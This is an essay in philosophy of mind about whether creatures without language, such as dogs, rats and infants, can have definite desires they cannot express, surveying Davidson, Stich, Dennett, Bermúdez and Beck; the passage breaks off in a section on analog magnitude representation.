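# Whether a Mind Without Human Language Could Have Motivations It Cannot Express

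## What it means for a motivation to be inexpressible

An inexpressible motivation is a state that moves a creature to act, but the creature has no way to convey what the motivation is directed at. Philosophers and psychologists encounter this idea when they consider minds without human language, such as those of animals, infants, the few people who reach adulthood without any language, and the aliens in thought experiments. Whether such motivations exist, and how far they could be beyond human understanding, depends on three questions that are easy to confuse.

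A dog whining at a closed door illustrates the difference between the questions of content, conveyance and comprehension. Its owner supposes that it wants to go out. The question of content is whether the dog wants anything definite, such as being in the garden, or is only restless. If it does want something definite, the question of conveyance is whether it can get this across. It may be unable to, since it would whine the same way for the garden, for a squirrel in the garden or for the child who left by that door an hour ago. The question of comprehension is whether a mind could want something that people would fail to understand even with unlimited time and patient help from that mind.

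Whether a motivation has definite content, whether the mind that has it can convey it, and whether humans could understand it are different questions, and answering one need not settle the others. A dog may want something definite and convey all of it, and a mind may fail to convey a want that any human would understand at once. The only strict connection is that if a mind's motivations have no definite content, it has nothing in particular to convey and others have nothing in particular to misunderstand.

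### The basic terms

A motivation, in the broad sense, is any internal state that moves a creature to act, such as an itch or the ambition to become a doctor. Philosophers often use "desire" more narrowly, though they disagree about how narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account ties desire to action. In its simplest version, a creature desires an outcome if it is disposed to act so as to bring that outcome about. This is too broad, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter but does not want to. Michael Smith and others therefore define desiring an outcome as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to produce it. If Janet wants a yellow mango, for example, she is disposed to go to the fridge or the shop or ask a friend, though she may do none of these if she is asleep or wants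 something else more. This version also has counterexamples. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player whose nerves make him serve in just the way he believes will produce a double fault, though he does not want one.

A goal-directed desire is a motivation that represents an outcome and guides action because the creature expects the action to bring the outcome about. Experimenters can test for such desires in animals that cannot answer questions. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* gives the two classic criteria, which are that the action must depend on the goal's current value to the animal and on the causal link between the action and its outcome. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes outcome devaluation, the usual test of the first criterion. Rats learn in separate sessions to press one lever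 for food pellets and another for a sugar solution. The experimenters let them have their fill of one of these, then present both levers together. The rats press the lever for the other food more. Neither lever delivers anything during this test, so the rats cannot be learning then which one to press. The natural interpretation is that they remember what each lever produced and choose according to its current value to them.

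A bare drive can be present without any such desire. *Animal emotion*, a paper on how to define emotion across species, describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them. When he later tested them without rewards, those that were now hungry pressed no more than those that were still well fed. Only rats that had already eaten the food while hungry pressed in line with their hunger. It seems that hunger alone did not raise the value of that particular outcome, and that the rats first had to learn what the food was worth to them when hungry. Hunger is a motivation on either view, but whether it is also a desire is disputed. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, argues that it is a desire to eat that derives from no other desire, while Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, argues that it is not a desire.

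The content of a mental state is what the state is about, and for a desire this is the state of affairs that would satisfy it. If the dog wants the child who left, bringing the child in through another door will satisfy the dog, but if it wants the garden, the dog will still want it after the child returns.

Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention, the state behind acting on purpose. A person's dread of a storm has intentionality because it is about the storm, even if the person doesn't intend to do anything. A propositional attitude is a state whose content can be given by a "that" clause. The same entry gives the example "Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist", where the words after "that" form a complete sentence stating what Ava believes. A desire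 can take the same form, as when Ava desires that Jospin win.

Concepts are the reusable parts of such thoughts. The thought that birds fly, an example from Shea's *Concepts* (2024), combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying. According to many theorists, the parts must recombine freely, so that a thinker who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. A thinker can sort things into categories without having concepts in this sense. English speakers, for example, hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without needing a concept of either sound that they could use in deliberate thinking. Some animal researchers use the term more loosely than philosophers do. Shea observes that when they ask about a "concept", they often want to know whether an animal's responses generalise across a category, or whether it can learn an abstract relation such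 as same and different. Experiments that show either ability may not test for free recombination.

### Showing, communicating and describing

A creature shows a want when its behaviour reveals it, whether or not the creature means to inform anyone. A dog's whine may show a want only in this sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Descartes accepted that animals express their passions through cries, songs and gestures, but denied that they ever put signs together to declare their thoughts to others.

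Communication, in which a creature produces a signal for someone to understand, falls between the cry and the declaration. Philosophers disagree about how much it demands of the signaller. H. P. Grice's 1957 account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), requires the signaller to intend three things: that the signal produce a response in an audience, that the audience recognise this intention, and that the recognition be part of the audience's reason for responding. Daniel Dennett reads Grice as concluding that only a creature able to think about what others think about its thoughts can communicate, which would rule out most animals and young children. Richard Moore sets a much lower bar for intentional communication, requiring only a message, an "act of address" that marks the message as meant for the receiver, and an understanding by both parties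 that others have goals. They need not understand that others have beliefs. A dog that whines, turns to look at its owner and whines again might meet Moore's conditions but fail Grice's, at least as Dennett reads them.

Researchers who work with animals and infants need criteria they can apply to behaviour. *Are Dogs Able to Communicate with Their Owners about a Desirable Food* traces the usual criteria to Bates and colleagues, who developed them for infants too young to speak; Leavens and colleagues later used them with chimpanzees. In the same tradition, Worsley and O'Hara (2018), in *Cross-species referential signalling events in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, define a referential gesture as a bodily movement that has no mechanical effect and that the signaller repeats and elaborates until it gets a specific response from an intended recipient. By that standard, a dog that scratches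 at a door to force it open is trying to get out, while a dog that scratches lightly, looks round, and scratches more insistently when nobody comes is more plausibly making a request.

An animal's failure to signal for something is weak evidence that it doesn't want it. *Out-of-reach rewards elicit human-oriented referential communicative behaviours in family dogs* reports that dogs signalled to people when they could not reach a reward, but pigs kept as family pets did not. It would be rash to infer that the pigs did not want the reward.

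To describe a want is to say in a sentence what would satisfy it. The describer need not be the one who has the want, and for creatures without language it is always someone else. Many philosophers hold that a statement of what someone thinks should use only concepts the thinker has. If a man believes his car is in the driveway, for example, stating his belief in terms of particle physics would misreport it, even if the physics described the car correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) surveys the opposing view that some mental states represent the world even though whoever has them lacks the concepts needed to specify what they represent. If some wants are like that, an observer could describe a want that its owner could not describe, or even think about in the observer's terms.

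David Armstrong argued that when people say Fido believes the cat is up the tree, they pick out the situation the belief is about without saying how Fido thinks of cats and trees. Philosophers call this a *de re* ascription. A *de dicto* ascription also tries to capture the thinker's own way of thinking. The distinction also applies to wants. "The dog wants to be in the garden" can be true *de re* even if the dog has nothing like the human concept of a garden. So the complaint that human words never quite fit an animal's want may be only about how the animal thinks of its goal, not about what the goal is.

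### In practice, in principle, and for whom

In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, the philosopher Hofweber draws distinctions to address the related question of whether some facts are ineffable, meaning that humans can neither state nor think them. His definitions cover propositions that are not true as well as those that are, so they also apply to the content of a desire, which is often something that has not happened yet.

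He begins by setting feelings aside. A person who says "I can't tell you how happy I am" can do so by saying "very, very happy." But words can't make the hearer feel the same or give them a sense of what such happiness is like. Much of what seems inexpressible in an animal's wants may be of this sort. People can say that a dog wants to follow a scent to the animal that left it, but no sentence will let them smell what the dog smells. This failure to convey an experience doesn't settle whether the sentence states the want correctly.

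Other contents are inexpressible only because people lack the resources, such as time and memory. Hofweber's example is the exact distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other, at one moment. With about 10<sup>24</sup> grains, nobody could live long enough to say or think it all, yet anyone could state the distance for any given pair. Such a fact is ineffable *de facto*, or in practice. A content is completely ineffable, or ineffable in principle, if human minds are the wrong kind of mind to represent it, so that even unlimited time and memory would not help. Hofweber imagines a being that has mastered human language and can think such a content, but still cannot communicate it.

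He also asks "ineffable for whom?" and answers that he is concerned with what humans can represent. For a motivation, the question applies to at least the creature that has it and the people trying to understand it. The dog's owner can state the dog's want for the garden, even though the dog cannot. Hofweber also sets aside thoughts that someone can have but not put into words, such as the insights that mystics claim. The study of motivation cannot set such cases aside, because a creature without language may be unable to put any of its wants into words.

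Two more of his cautions apply here. First, the unknowable is different from the ineffable. Nobody can now find out whether the number of grains of sand on Earth was odd or even on 18 February 1923, but either answer is easy to state. What a particular dog wanted last Tuesday may be unknowable in the same way. Second, some contents seem private only because of who has them. If "I am hungry now" expresses something that nobody else could express at any other time, then ineffable truths are everywhere, and nothing interesting follows. A dog's desire that *it* should go out raises no deeper difficulty.

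### Grades of inexpressibility

A want can be inexpressible to different degrees. In the mildest case, only a channel is missing. A paralysed patient may want water and have the words to ask for it, but be unable to move any muscle. Most theories of desire allow for this, since something can block a disposition to act without removing it. They differ on whether a being that never had any capacity to act could have desires. Galen Strawson allows that it could, because he ties desire to dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure. Timothy Schroeder ties desire to a form of learning from reward, so his theory would allow desires even in a being that could neither move nor feel, provided it could represent and learn in the right way. On the action-based account, it is much harder to see what would make any of such a being's states a desire.

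A mind may also lack a word for what it wants. For example, a toddler may want the box that plays a certain tune but not know what to call it. Teaching the toddler the name, or coining one, removes the obstacle, so this motivation too is inexpressible only in practice.

A want is harder to classify when words fit its format badly. For example, an animal may represent the spot it is heading for in something like a map, while a sentence gives only "near the oak, a little to the left". Longer descriptions may keep getting closer indefinitely, in which case the shortfall resembles the sand grains, or they may miss something in the way the goal is represented. Philosophers disagree about which is right. Hofweber's definition doesn't settle the question because it concerns only conceptual representation. He notes that one could photograph something ineffable and so represent it in another way.

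The most extreme cases are wants for which humans have no concept and could not acquire one. Hofweber uses the example of a honeybee, which can represent where nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. A being whose conceptual abilities exceeded those of humans as much as humans' exceed the bee's might want something that humans could not represent.

The dog at the door is near the mild end. It has a channel but no words, and it may represent the outdoors in a format unlike a sentence, but nothing about going outside is beyond human concepts. An infant who reaches for a toy also lacks a word, but for a shorter time, since deictic gestures such as pointing appear at around twelve months and speech follows. The imagined alien has a channel and a full command of human vocabulary, yet its motivation may still be at the far end. Because a mute animal's thirst is easier to understand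 than the fluent alien's ambition, the grades do not measure how articulate a creature is.

### Which evidence bears on which question

Experiments that change the value of an outcome, or put two outcomes in competition, provide evidence about a motivation's content. They can show that an animal or an infant is pursuing one thing rather than another, but only among the alternatives the experimenter thought to offer. People who acquired language late can sometimes recall what they wanted before they had language. Their memories are first-person evidence about content, although they now come in words the person did not have at the time.

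Attempts to teach animals symbols, or to decode the signals they already use, provide evidence about conveyance. If an animal begins to ask for something once it has a symbol for it, the obstacle was a missing word or channel. If it never asks, it may not want the thing, may be unable to use symbols, or may have no interest in the exercise. Researchers can look inside artificial systems for states that steer behaviour, without waiting for a signal, and this provides evidence about content. If they find a state that no existing term fits, they still have to establish whether a word or a concept is missing.

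Experiments help least in testing whether a want is beyond human comprehension. An experimenter must be able to describe an outcome in order to vary it and watch the effect, so humans can describe, at least *de re*, any want that such a test identifies. The case for wants beyond all human concepts therefore has to rest mainly on philosophical argument, and no one who makes that argument can give an example, as Hofweber concedes about ineffable facts.

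## Arguments that desire requires language, and the replies

Several philosophers have argued that a creature without language cannot have desires with definite content. If they are right, a dog has no definite desire that it is unable to express. Their opponents reply that behaviour, learning or evolution can give a desire its content without language.

Much of the modern debate concerns an imaginary dog from Norman Malcolm's *Thoughtless Brutes* (1972). The dog chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they might well be right.

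Malcolm nevertheless denied that the dog *has the thought that* the cat went up the oak. Österman explains in *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human* that having a thought, in Malcolm's sense, means framing a proposition, which Malcolm did not think dogs do. The same distinction seems to apply to wanting. A dog could want to catch the cat without framing the proposition that it catches the cat.

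On Österman's reading, Malcolm also rejected the idea that a belief is a hidden state causing what the animal does. On this view, saying that a cat at a mouse hole believes a mouse may come out only places its watching in the larger pattern of cats hunting mice. If wanting works the same way, the cat's desire for the mouse is visible in its stalking, and no part of the desire is hidden. This is less convincing for a cat stuck in the kitchen, which may still want the mouse although it is doing nothing about it. Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Österman contrasts with Malcolm, regards beliefs and intentions as separate from actions and sometimes as their causes, which makes it easier to understand wants that an animal doesn't act on.

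Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom Malcolm followed, suggested a limit to what people can sensibly say about a dog. *Wittgenstein and Animal Minds* (1996) discusses his remark that a dog believes its master is at the door, and his question whether it can also believe its master will come the day after tomorrow. Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, gives a similar remark, that a dog can expect its master to beat it but not to beat it tomorrow. A dog can run to the door at the sound of a key or cringe from a raised hand, but it is hard to think of anything it could do that would show it had a particular day in mind.

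In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) develops this into a general position between lingualism, which denies that animals without language have any thoughts, and mentalism, which holds that their thoughts differ from human ones only in degree. He holds that animals can have simple thoughts, of the kind their behaviour can display. Even then, the description fits awkwardly, because words such as "believes" are connected to other concepts in ways that go beyond anything the animal does.

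Applied to desire, Glock's position implies that a dog can want to go out now but cannot want to go out on Thursday. If the dog learned to prepare on Wednesdays for something that happened only on Thursdays, however, observers would have a reason to credit it with wants about the next day. On this view, a dog can have only wants that some behaviour of its own could reveal, although it may at times have no opportunity to behave in that way.

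### Which tree the dog has in mind

Davidson argues in "Rational Animals" (1982), reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), that a creature cannot have any thoughts unless it has language. By "thoughts" he means all propositional attitudes, so the conclusion covers desires and intentions as well as beliefs.

Davidson adds to Malcolm's story that the oak is the oldest tree in view and the same tree the cat climbed in an earlier chase. He asks whether the dog's belief is about the oldest tree or about the tree the cat climbed before, and finds it hard to make sense of these questions. Such questions usually have answers for people, because a person can believe something under one description and not under another. In a similar example from Couto (2022), Fido wags his tail because his owner, the President of the United States, is home. Nobody supposes Fido believes that the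 President is home, but nothing in his behaviour distinguishes that belief from the belief that his owner is home.

One reply is to make the report *de re*, claiming only that the dog thinks, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson answers that the report still implies that the dog picks out the tree in some way, and asks what that way could be. He argues that the dog could hardly think of it as a tree without knowing a good deal about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He doesn't insist on any particular item, but someone who believed none of these things would have no beliefs about trees.

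His first argument, from the holism of thought, therefore runs roughly as follows:

1. A thought has the content it has only because of its place in a dense network of beliefs.
2. Even a simple thought about a cat and a tree needs many general beliefs about cats and trees.
3. A creature has such a network only if its actual and potential behaviour forms a very complex pattern.
4. Only creatures with language have behaviour that complex.
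5. So creatures without language have no thoughts.

The argument extends to desire because a desire needs the same network of beliefs. Davidson points out that a person who hopes or fears that the cat went up the oak needs as many beliefs about cats and trees as a person who believes that it did. If the dog can't think of the cat as a cat, it can't want to catch the cat, at least not under that description.

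*Pensamento e fala* (2013), the Portuguese translation of Davidson's 1975 essay "Thought and Talk", gives another reason to doubt attributions of desire to creatures without language. People explain an action by pairing a desire with a belief. A man raises his arm because he wants to attract a friend's attention and believes that raising his arm will do so. But wherever one set of beliefs and desires explains an action, a quite different set will explain it equally well. A dog digging in a flower bed may want a bone and believe that one is there, or want to lie somewhere cool and believe that the soil underneath is cool. Further observation, such as testing for outcome devaluation, can rule out many such pairs. Davidson worries that even a large sample of behaviour may leave too many alternatives.

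Davidson concedes that his points about networks and descriptions do not prove that thought requires language. By themselves, he writes, they suggest only that there probably can't be much thought without language. This is compatible with Glock's view that the argument from holism sheds light on how far thought depends on language but does not rule out simple thoughts in animals.

The weakest step in Davidson's argument seems to be his claim about how large a network of beliefs a desire requires. A three-year-old who doesn't know that trees need water can still want to climb one. If a few beliefs are enough for the child, Davidson needs to explain why the dog's few beliefs are not enough, and he declines to say which beliefs matter.

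Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, objects to the arguments about definite content and about descriptions. She reconstructs each as an inference from the premise that propositional attitudes and language share a property to the conclusion that the attitudes require language. This follows only if nothing except language has the property. She also doubts that all human beliefs have definite content. Even if thought had to resemble language, an animal might think in an internal code, as Jerry Fodor proposed, without being able to speak or understand a word.

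Stephen Stich's 1979 paper *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* reached a more equivocal conclusion than Davidson did. Suppose people say that a dog, Fido, believes there is a bone in the yard. Understanding the word "bone" involves knowing many things Fido doesn't, such as that bones are parts of skeletons. Replacing it with "thing to chew" or "food" brings in other concepts he lacks. Stich argued that people can comfortably state the content of someone's belief only when that person's related beliefs are largely like their own. Fido's are not, so no English sentence states exactly what he believes. Yet Fido has states that work much as beliefs do, combining with his desires to produce action. Couto quotes Stich's answer to whether animals have beliefs, which Stich took from his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

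Stich's argument also applies to what Fido wants. "Fido wants a bone" attributes to him a desire for part of a skeleton, and he has never thought about skeletons. Some of this mismatch is easy to correct. If he is equally content with bone-shaped rawhide, "bone" was too narrow, and his owner can say so. The mismatch that remains after such corrections is what matters here, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a fact about Fido that English leaves out or no fact at all.

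### From surprise to the concept of belief

Davidson puts more weight on a second argument. Roskies calls it his Master Argument and sets it out in three premises:

1. A creature with any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

It follows that a creature with any propositional attitude, including desire, has language. The argument applies to desire because of its first premise. Davidson thinks that a creature without beliefs could not desire one outcome rather than another.

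Davidson uses an example about a coin to argue that believers need the concept of belief. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. If he merely changed his mind, a new belief would replace the old one. To be surprised, he must also notice the contrast between his old belief and his new one, and so come to believe that the old one was false, which is a belief about a belief. He grants that a creature could be startled without any of this. But he thinks that having any single belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that any creature with such a stock must be capable of surprise.

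Davidson connects the concept of belief to language through the concept of truth. Having the concept of belief means understanding that a belief may be correct or incorrect, and so having the idea of a world that is independent of what one thinks about it. He argues that creatures that talk to each other have this idea, because they can disagree only if they take themselves to be talking about the same world. He admits that he does not know how to show that communication is the only way to get the idea, and offers an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance, while someone free to move could take a second sighting and triangulate. Similarly, he suggests, two creatures that respond to the same object and to each other can get the idea of how things are objectively, with language as the baseline between them.

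Murphy illustrates triangulation with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as though it were a gazelle. The other can now observe a response that doesn't fit the situation, and the pair might develop a way of reacting to such mistakes. A lone monkey could also make mistakes, but on Davidson's view it could never recognise them as mistakes. The example makes the social part of the idea plausible, but the monkeys don't have to speak for the mistake to become noticeable. Roskies likewise objects that triangulation doesn't obviously require speech rather than some other joint activity. She adds that a creature must already see its partner as part of an external world before the partner can help, so the idea of an external world can't come from triangulation.

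Her main objection is that "concept of belief" is ambiguous. In the most demanding sense, a creature has the concept only if it can attribute false beliefs to others. Children are usually thought to be able to do this from about the age of four. But two-year-olds say things like "I want the green monkey!", and it would be very odd to deny that they want it. So a creature can have beliefs without having the concept in this sense. Some psychologists think infants understand false beliefs much earlier, before they can talk. If so, the argument fails instead at its next step, the claim that the concept requires language.

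In the weakest sense, having the concept of belief means only appreciating that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies argues that creatures without language can do this, since infants and monkeys look longer at events that violate their expectations. An intermediate sense requires attributing representational states to others. She considers the evidence for this ability less clear, and accepts that there is no compelling evidence that nonhuman animals attribute beliefs as such. But she thinks Davidson must show that believers need this ability and has not done so. In her view, his argument seems convincing because readers take the concept in a weak sense when he says that believers need it, and in a strong sense when he says that it requires language.

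The weak sense may be weaker than Davidson intended. An infant that looks longer at an odd result has detected a mismatch, but a smoke alarm does that too, and Davidson could say the infant is startled rather than surprised. Couto notes that he later stopped relying on surprise and argued directly from the concept of belief, which she thinks protects him from the objections to the argument from surprise. But the more self-awareness Davidson builds into the concept of belief, the less reason there is to think every believer needs it. Roskies observes that a creature could hardly have beliefs about its beliefs unless it could already believe things.

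As Davidson reads him, Malcolm holds that language separates creatures that merely think from those that also have the concept of a thought. Davidson agrees that the concept needs language, but denies that a creature can think without having the concept. He discusses a counterexample from Donald Weiss, a "superdog" called Arthur who hatches alone on Earth and never meets another creature. Arthur heats a strange metal and hammers it, but it won't bend. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson accepts that if Arthur was surprised, then Arthur has thoughts, but he disputes whether Weiss is justified in describing Arthur's movements in such terms. Arthur also appears to want to shape the metal, since he keeps the same goal while changing his method. But Arthur is invented, so the story is evidence only of what people would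 be inclined to say about him.

Davidson knows that people successfully explain what dogs do by giving them beliefs and desires. He compares these people to a man who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and supposes that one wants to destroy an aeroplane. The man's predictions come true and he has no better explanation, so he may be justified, but he is wrong. The missile moves as it does because engineers had the desire that he attributes to it. Davidson acknowledges that animals are far more like people than missiles are, and that nobody has a better way of explaining what animals do.

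Couto concludes from such passages that Davidson was a sceptic rather than a denier. On her reading, he showed only that people can never confirm that animals think, and he left open whether they do. This reading fits his repeated admissions that he had no proof, but it fits less well with his stated thesis, which is about what a creature without language can have, not just what others can know about it.

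### Fixing content without words

In his 2003 book *Thinking Without Words*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that desires can get their content without language. On his account, a creature wants the state of affairs that would satisfy its desire, and believes whatever would have to be true for its behaviour to bring that about. An animal that turns over a log to eat the grubs beneath it wants grubs and believes that there are grubs under the log, because turning over the log will get it grubs only if some are there. Bermúdez agrees with Davidson that thinking about thoughts requires language, but denies that a creature has to think about thoughts in order to have any.

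It is hard to say what counts as satisfying a desire without already assuming what the creature wants. Bertrand Russell suggested in 1921 that a desire is for whatever ends the restless behaviour. Wittgenstein objected that if a man wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, it would follow that he wanted the punch. A natural repair is to require that the outcome also act as a reward, making the creature more likely to repeat the behaviour, which a punch does not do.

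Fred Dretske made learning central to his account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose some state inside an animal reliably occurs when food is near, and the animal learns to approach when the state occurs because doing so brings food. The state now controls the approach because it indicates food, and Dretske says that this makes it a representation of food. The animal wants, roughly, whatever works as a reward for it. Ruth Millikan bases her account on evolution. She holds that a desire has the function of helping to bring about a certain outcome because bringing about such outcomes helped earlier creatures to survive and reproduce. A desire can have this function even if it usually fails, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although almost none do.

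Both accounts allow an animal without language to have desires and to fail to satisfy them, but neither removes all doubt about what it wants. Murphy describes an orchid whose lip resembles a female wasp, so that male wasps try to mate with it. A man can want to copulate without wanting offspring, or the reverse, and act accordingly, but Murphy thinks that for the wasp there is no distinction between the two. An appeal to evolution might suggest that the wasp wants offspring, but he doubts that survival value determines what copulation is for, because more offspring sometimes harm a species. Accounts based on history also have the awkward consequence that an exact copy of a dog, formed by chance a moment ago, would not want anything yet. It might run eagerly to its bowl, but it would have no past to give its desires content.

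Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and needs, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Davidson's missile would then have something like a desire, though a very meagre one. Critics object that this attributes desires to too many things. Dennett replies that the patterns in behaviour are real, and that a dog's are vastly richer than a missile's.

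### A dog that wants its buried bone

Suppose a dog buried a bone beside a shed three days ago. This morning it trots to the spot and digs, but a child has moved the bone. The dog sniffs at the hole, digs a little further along, and wanders off.

According to Davidson, the dog does not, strictly speaking, want its bone. It lacks the network of beliefs about bones, burial and ownership that would make its desire a desire for a bone rather than for the thing that smells of marrow. It also has no concept of belief, so it cannot take the empty hole as proof that its belief was false. It has learned to dig in certain places, and something now drives it to dig. "It wants its bone" is still the best explanation anyone has, and Davidson would not object to the owner's using it.

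On Bermúdez's account, people can investigate what the dog wants. The owner might offer it a different bone. If the dog takes the new bone, stops digging, and in future goes to the owner when it is in the same state, then any bone will do. If it drops the new bone and returns to the hole, it wants the one it buried, or at least one that smells like it. The owner could then test whether the dog wants the smell or the marrow, and whether it wants the bone or the pleasure of digging. But what satisfies the desire can't distinguish between two descriptions of it that pick out exactly the same outcomes. If the shed is the oldest building in the street, anything that satisfies a desire for the bone by the shed also satisfies a desire for the bone by the oldest building in the street.

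Dennett would begin by predicting the dog's behavior. If the dog wants the bone and believes it is beside the shed, it should dig there, keep other dogs away and go elsewhere if it sees the child carrying the bone off. If "it wants its bone" and "it wants the chewy thing it left there" lead to all the same predictions, Dennett would say that neither is the uniquely correct account of what the dog wants. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996) he suggested that human language may be unable to express a dog's thought simply because the language draws finer distinctions than the dog does. People could still describe the thought completely, though at length, for example by setting out what the dog would accept, what it would ignore and how it would respond if things changed.

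### What each account leaves unexpressed

If Davidson's thesis is true as he states it, a mind without language, such as a dog's, has no desires and so none that it cannot express. It can still have motivations in the broad sense, since Davidson allows that a creature may discriminate, learn and generalise without entertaining any proposition. In "Thought and Talk", he also allows for thoughts that a speaker cannot find words for and thoughts that no words exist for. On his view, then, desires that nobody can put into words could occur only in creatures that speak, such as fluent aliens.

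On Couto's sceptical reading, the dog may have definite desires that nobody could ever confirm. Being unknowable would not make them inexpressible, because someone who guessed right might be able to state them in ordinary English.

If Dennett is right that content is often indeterminate, a description of a desire may leave no further fact unexpressed. For example, an owner who says that the dog wants its bone, and adds what else it would accept, may not have missed a more exact desire. This applies only to distinctions that would not affect what the dog does, so there is still a definite fact about whether it wants the bone or a walk.

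Bermúdez, Dretske and Millikan more easily allow for a desire that an animal fails to convey. A dog shut indoors may want the bone by the shed and have no signal for it except the whine it also uses when it wants a walk. Its desire then has a content, which an owner who had watched it bury the bone could easily state. The dog cannot express this desire in practice, but humans could fully understand it.

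Dennett's remark about fine distinctions assumes that a sentence is more exact than the dog's thought. In some respects the dog's thought may be more exact, if the dog tracks the bone's smell or position in more detail than any sentence could give.

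## Arguments that animal thought has a form sentences cannot match

Jacob Beck argues in "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013) that animals have thoughts with definite content that no sentence expresses exactly, because the thoughts are structured so differently from sentences. Unlike Davidson, he has no doubt that animals think, and he holds that these thoughts are inner states that cause their behaviour. If he is right, a dog could have a definite want that nobody could put exactly into words, however much they knew about the dog.

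### Four explanations

Danón's *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística* (2016) sets out Beck's argument and disputes part of it. Both philosophers start from the difficulty of describing an animal's thoughts in ordinary words. As Stich pointed out, using "bone" to describe what a digging dog is thinking implies that the dog has ideas about skeletons. "Food" is too general, since the dog prefers bones to vegetables or noodles. Beck considers four explanations for the difficulty: researchers have not had enough time, animals cannot speak, the content of their thoughts is unfamiliar to people, or their thoughts have a nonlinguistic format.

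The most hopeful explanation for why researchers cannot yet state exactly what animals think is that they have not had enough time. Beck rejects this explanation because forty years of experiments have taught researchers a great deal about animal cognition without yielding sentences that state those thoughts exactly. That record is some evidence against the explanation, but it hardly shows that another forty years would not help.

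Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, argues that muteness does not explain the difficulty, because speech is not the only good evidence of what someone thinks. People can learn whether a man prefers pears to apples by asking him, or by offering him both fruits on many occasions and seeing which he takes. Speech would not necessarily remove the difficulty either. Beck notes that after researchers taught the chimpanzee Sarah a rudimentary language, they had to work out what her words meant.

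Animals may think about the world in ways that are foreign to people. A dog, for example, might group bones with things that no person would call bones. Beck answers that people can learn to understand unfamiliar ideas. A physics student who is baffled by "inertia" eventually masters it, and a scholar who spends years studying Aristotle comes to understand "eudaimonia" and can use the word to explain Aristotle's ethics. Beck also cites Susan Carey's evidence that humans and other species share early representations of objects, causes and agents. If so, much of what animals think should be familiar to people.

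Danón objects that the scholar may fully understand "eudaimonia" and still have no English phrase that means the same. Translators of such words rely on footnotes and long glosses. She draws on Dennett's distinction between expressing a thought, which requires words with the same content, and describing it, which requires only words about it. The scholar can describe what Aristotle meant, but Beck needed to show that the scholar could express it. So unfamiliar content may still partly explain why people can't express what animals think.

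### Matching words with words

Beck prefers the explanation from format and supports it with an idea from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine imagined a translator who must work out a completely unknown language from its speakers' behaviour alone, a task he called radical translation.

Beck uses German to illustrate how recurring words help a translator. A speaker says "Schnee ist weiss" and her friends nod. The translator learns very little from this, because the sentence could state any truth. But the speakers also accept "Schnee ist kalt" and "Milch ist weiss", reject "Schnee ist rot", and accept "Schnee!" only when there is snow around. Because the same words keep turning up, a guess about one sentence limits the possible meanings of the others. Once the translator has matched "Schnee" with "snow" and "weiss" with "white", new sentences containing those words become much easier to translate.

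Quine concluded that several equally good translations would always remain. Beck instead concludes from the example that people can translate sentences largely because they can match words with words. He thinks animals' thoughts also have parts, but that these parts don't correspond to words. If so, a translator would have nothing to match with words.

Beck compares putting an animal's thought into words to translating the *Mona Lisa* into English. "A woman smirking slyly" is correct, but there are countless ways to smirk slyly and the painting shows only one. Listing the colour of every tiny patch would be more exact and might let someone reproduce the painting. But the list would be about patches of colour, just as a list of the keystrokes needed to type a newspaper's front page would not be about the news. Beck claims only that animals' thoughts are not like sentences, not that animals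 literally think in pictures.

Danón thinks animals' thoughts are harder to describe than the portrait. "Woman" is too general to capture the portrait, but it is true of what the portrait shows. Danón argues that even general words misdescribe animals' thoughts. In an experiment she cites, Cheney and Seyfarth used a hidden loudspeaker to play a young vervet monkey's cries to a group of adult females. The caller's mother tended to look or move towards the sound, while the other females looked at the mother. They evidently connected her with the caller, but "mother" implies having given birth and "relative" implies shared blood or genes, and the monkeys probably have no concept of either. Danón concludes that animals' thoughts differ from human ones in content as well as format.

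Danón seems to hold the monkeys to a stricter standard than the painting. "Woman" applies to the painting because it depicts a woman, even though a painting has no knowledge of women. By the same test, "mother" applies to the vervets' thought, since they are looking at the mother. Danón could answer that the painting shows its subject *as* a woman, whereas the vervets may not think of the mother as a mother. But that concerns how they think of her, and people can still say *de re* whom they are thinking about.

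### Quantities without numerals

Beck's main example of a format for animal thought unlike that of sentences is the analog magnitude representation, which represents a quantity with something that itself varies in amount, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. These representations can stand for number, duration, rate or area. By contrast, the numeral "9" is no bigger than the numeral "8", and a reader can tell 80 from 81 as easily as 8 from 9.

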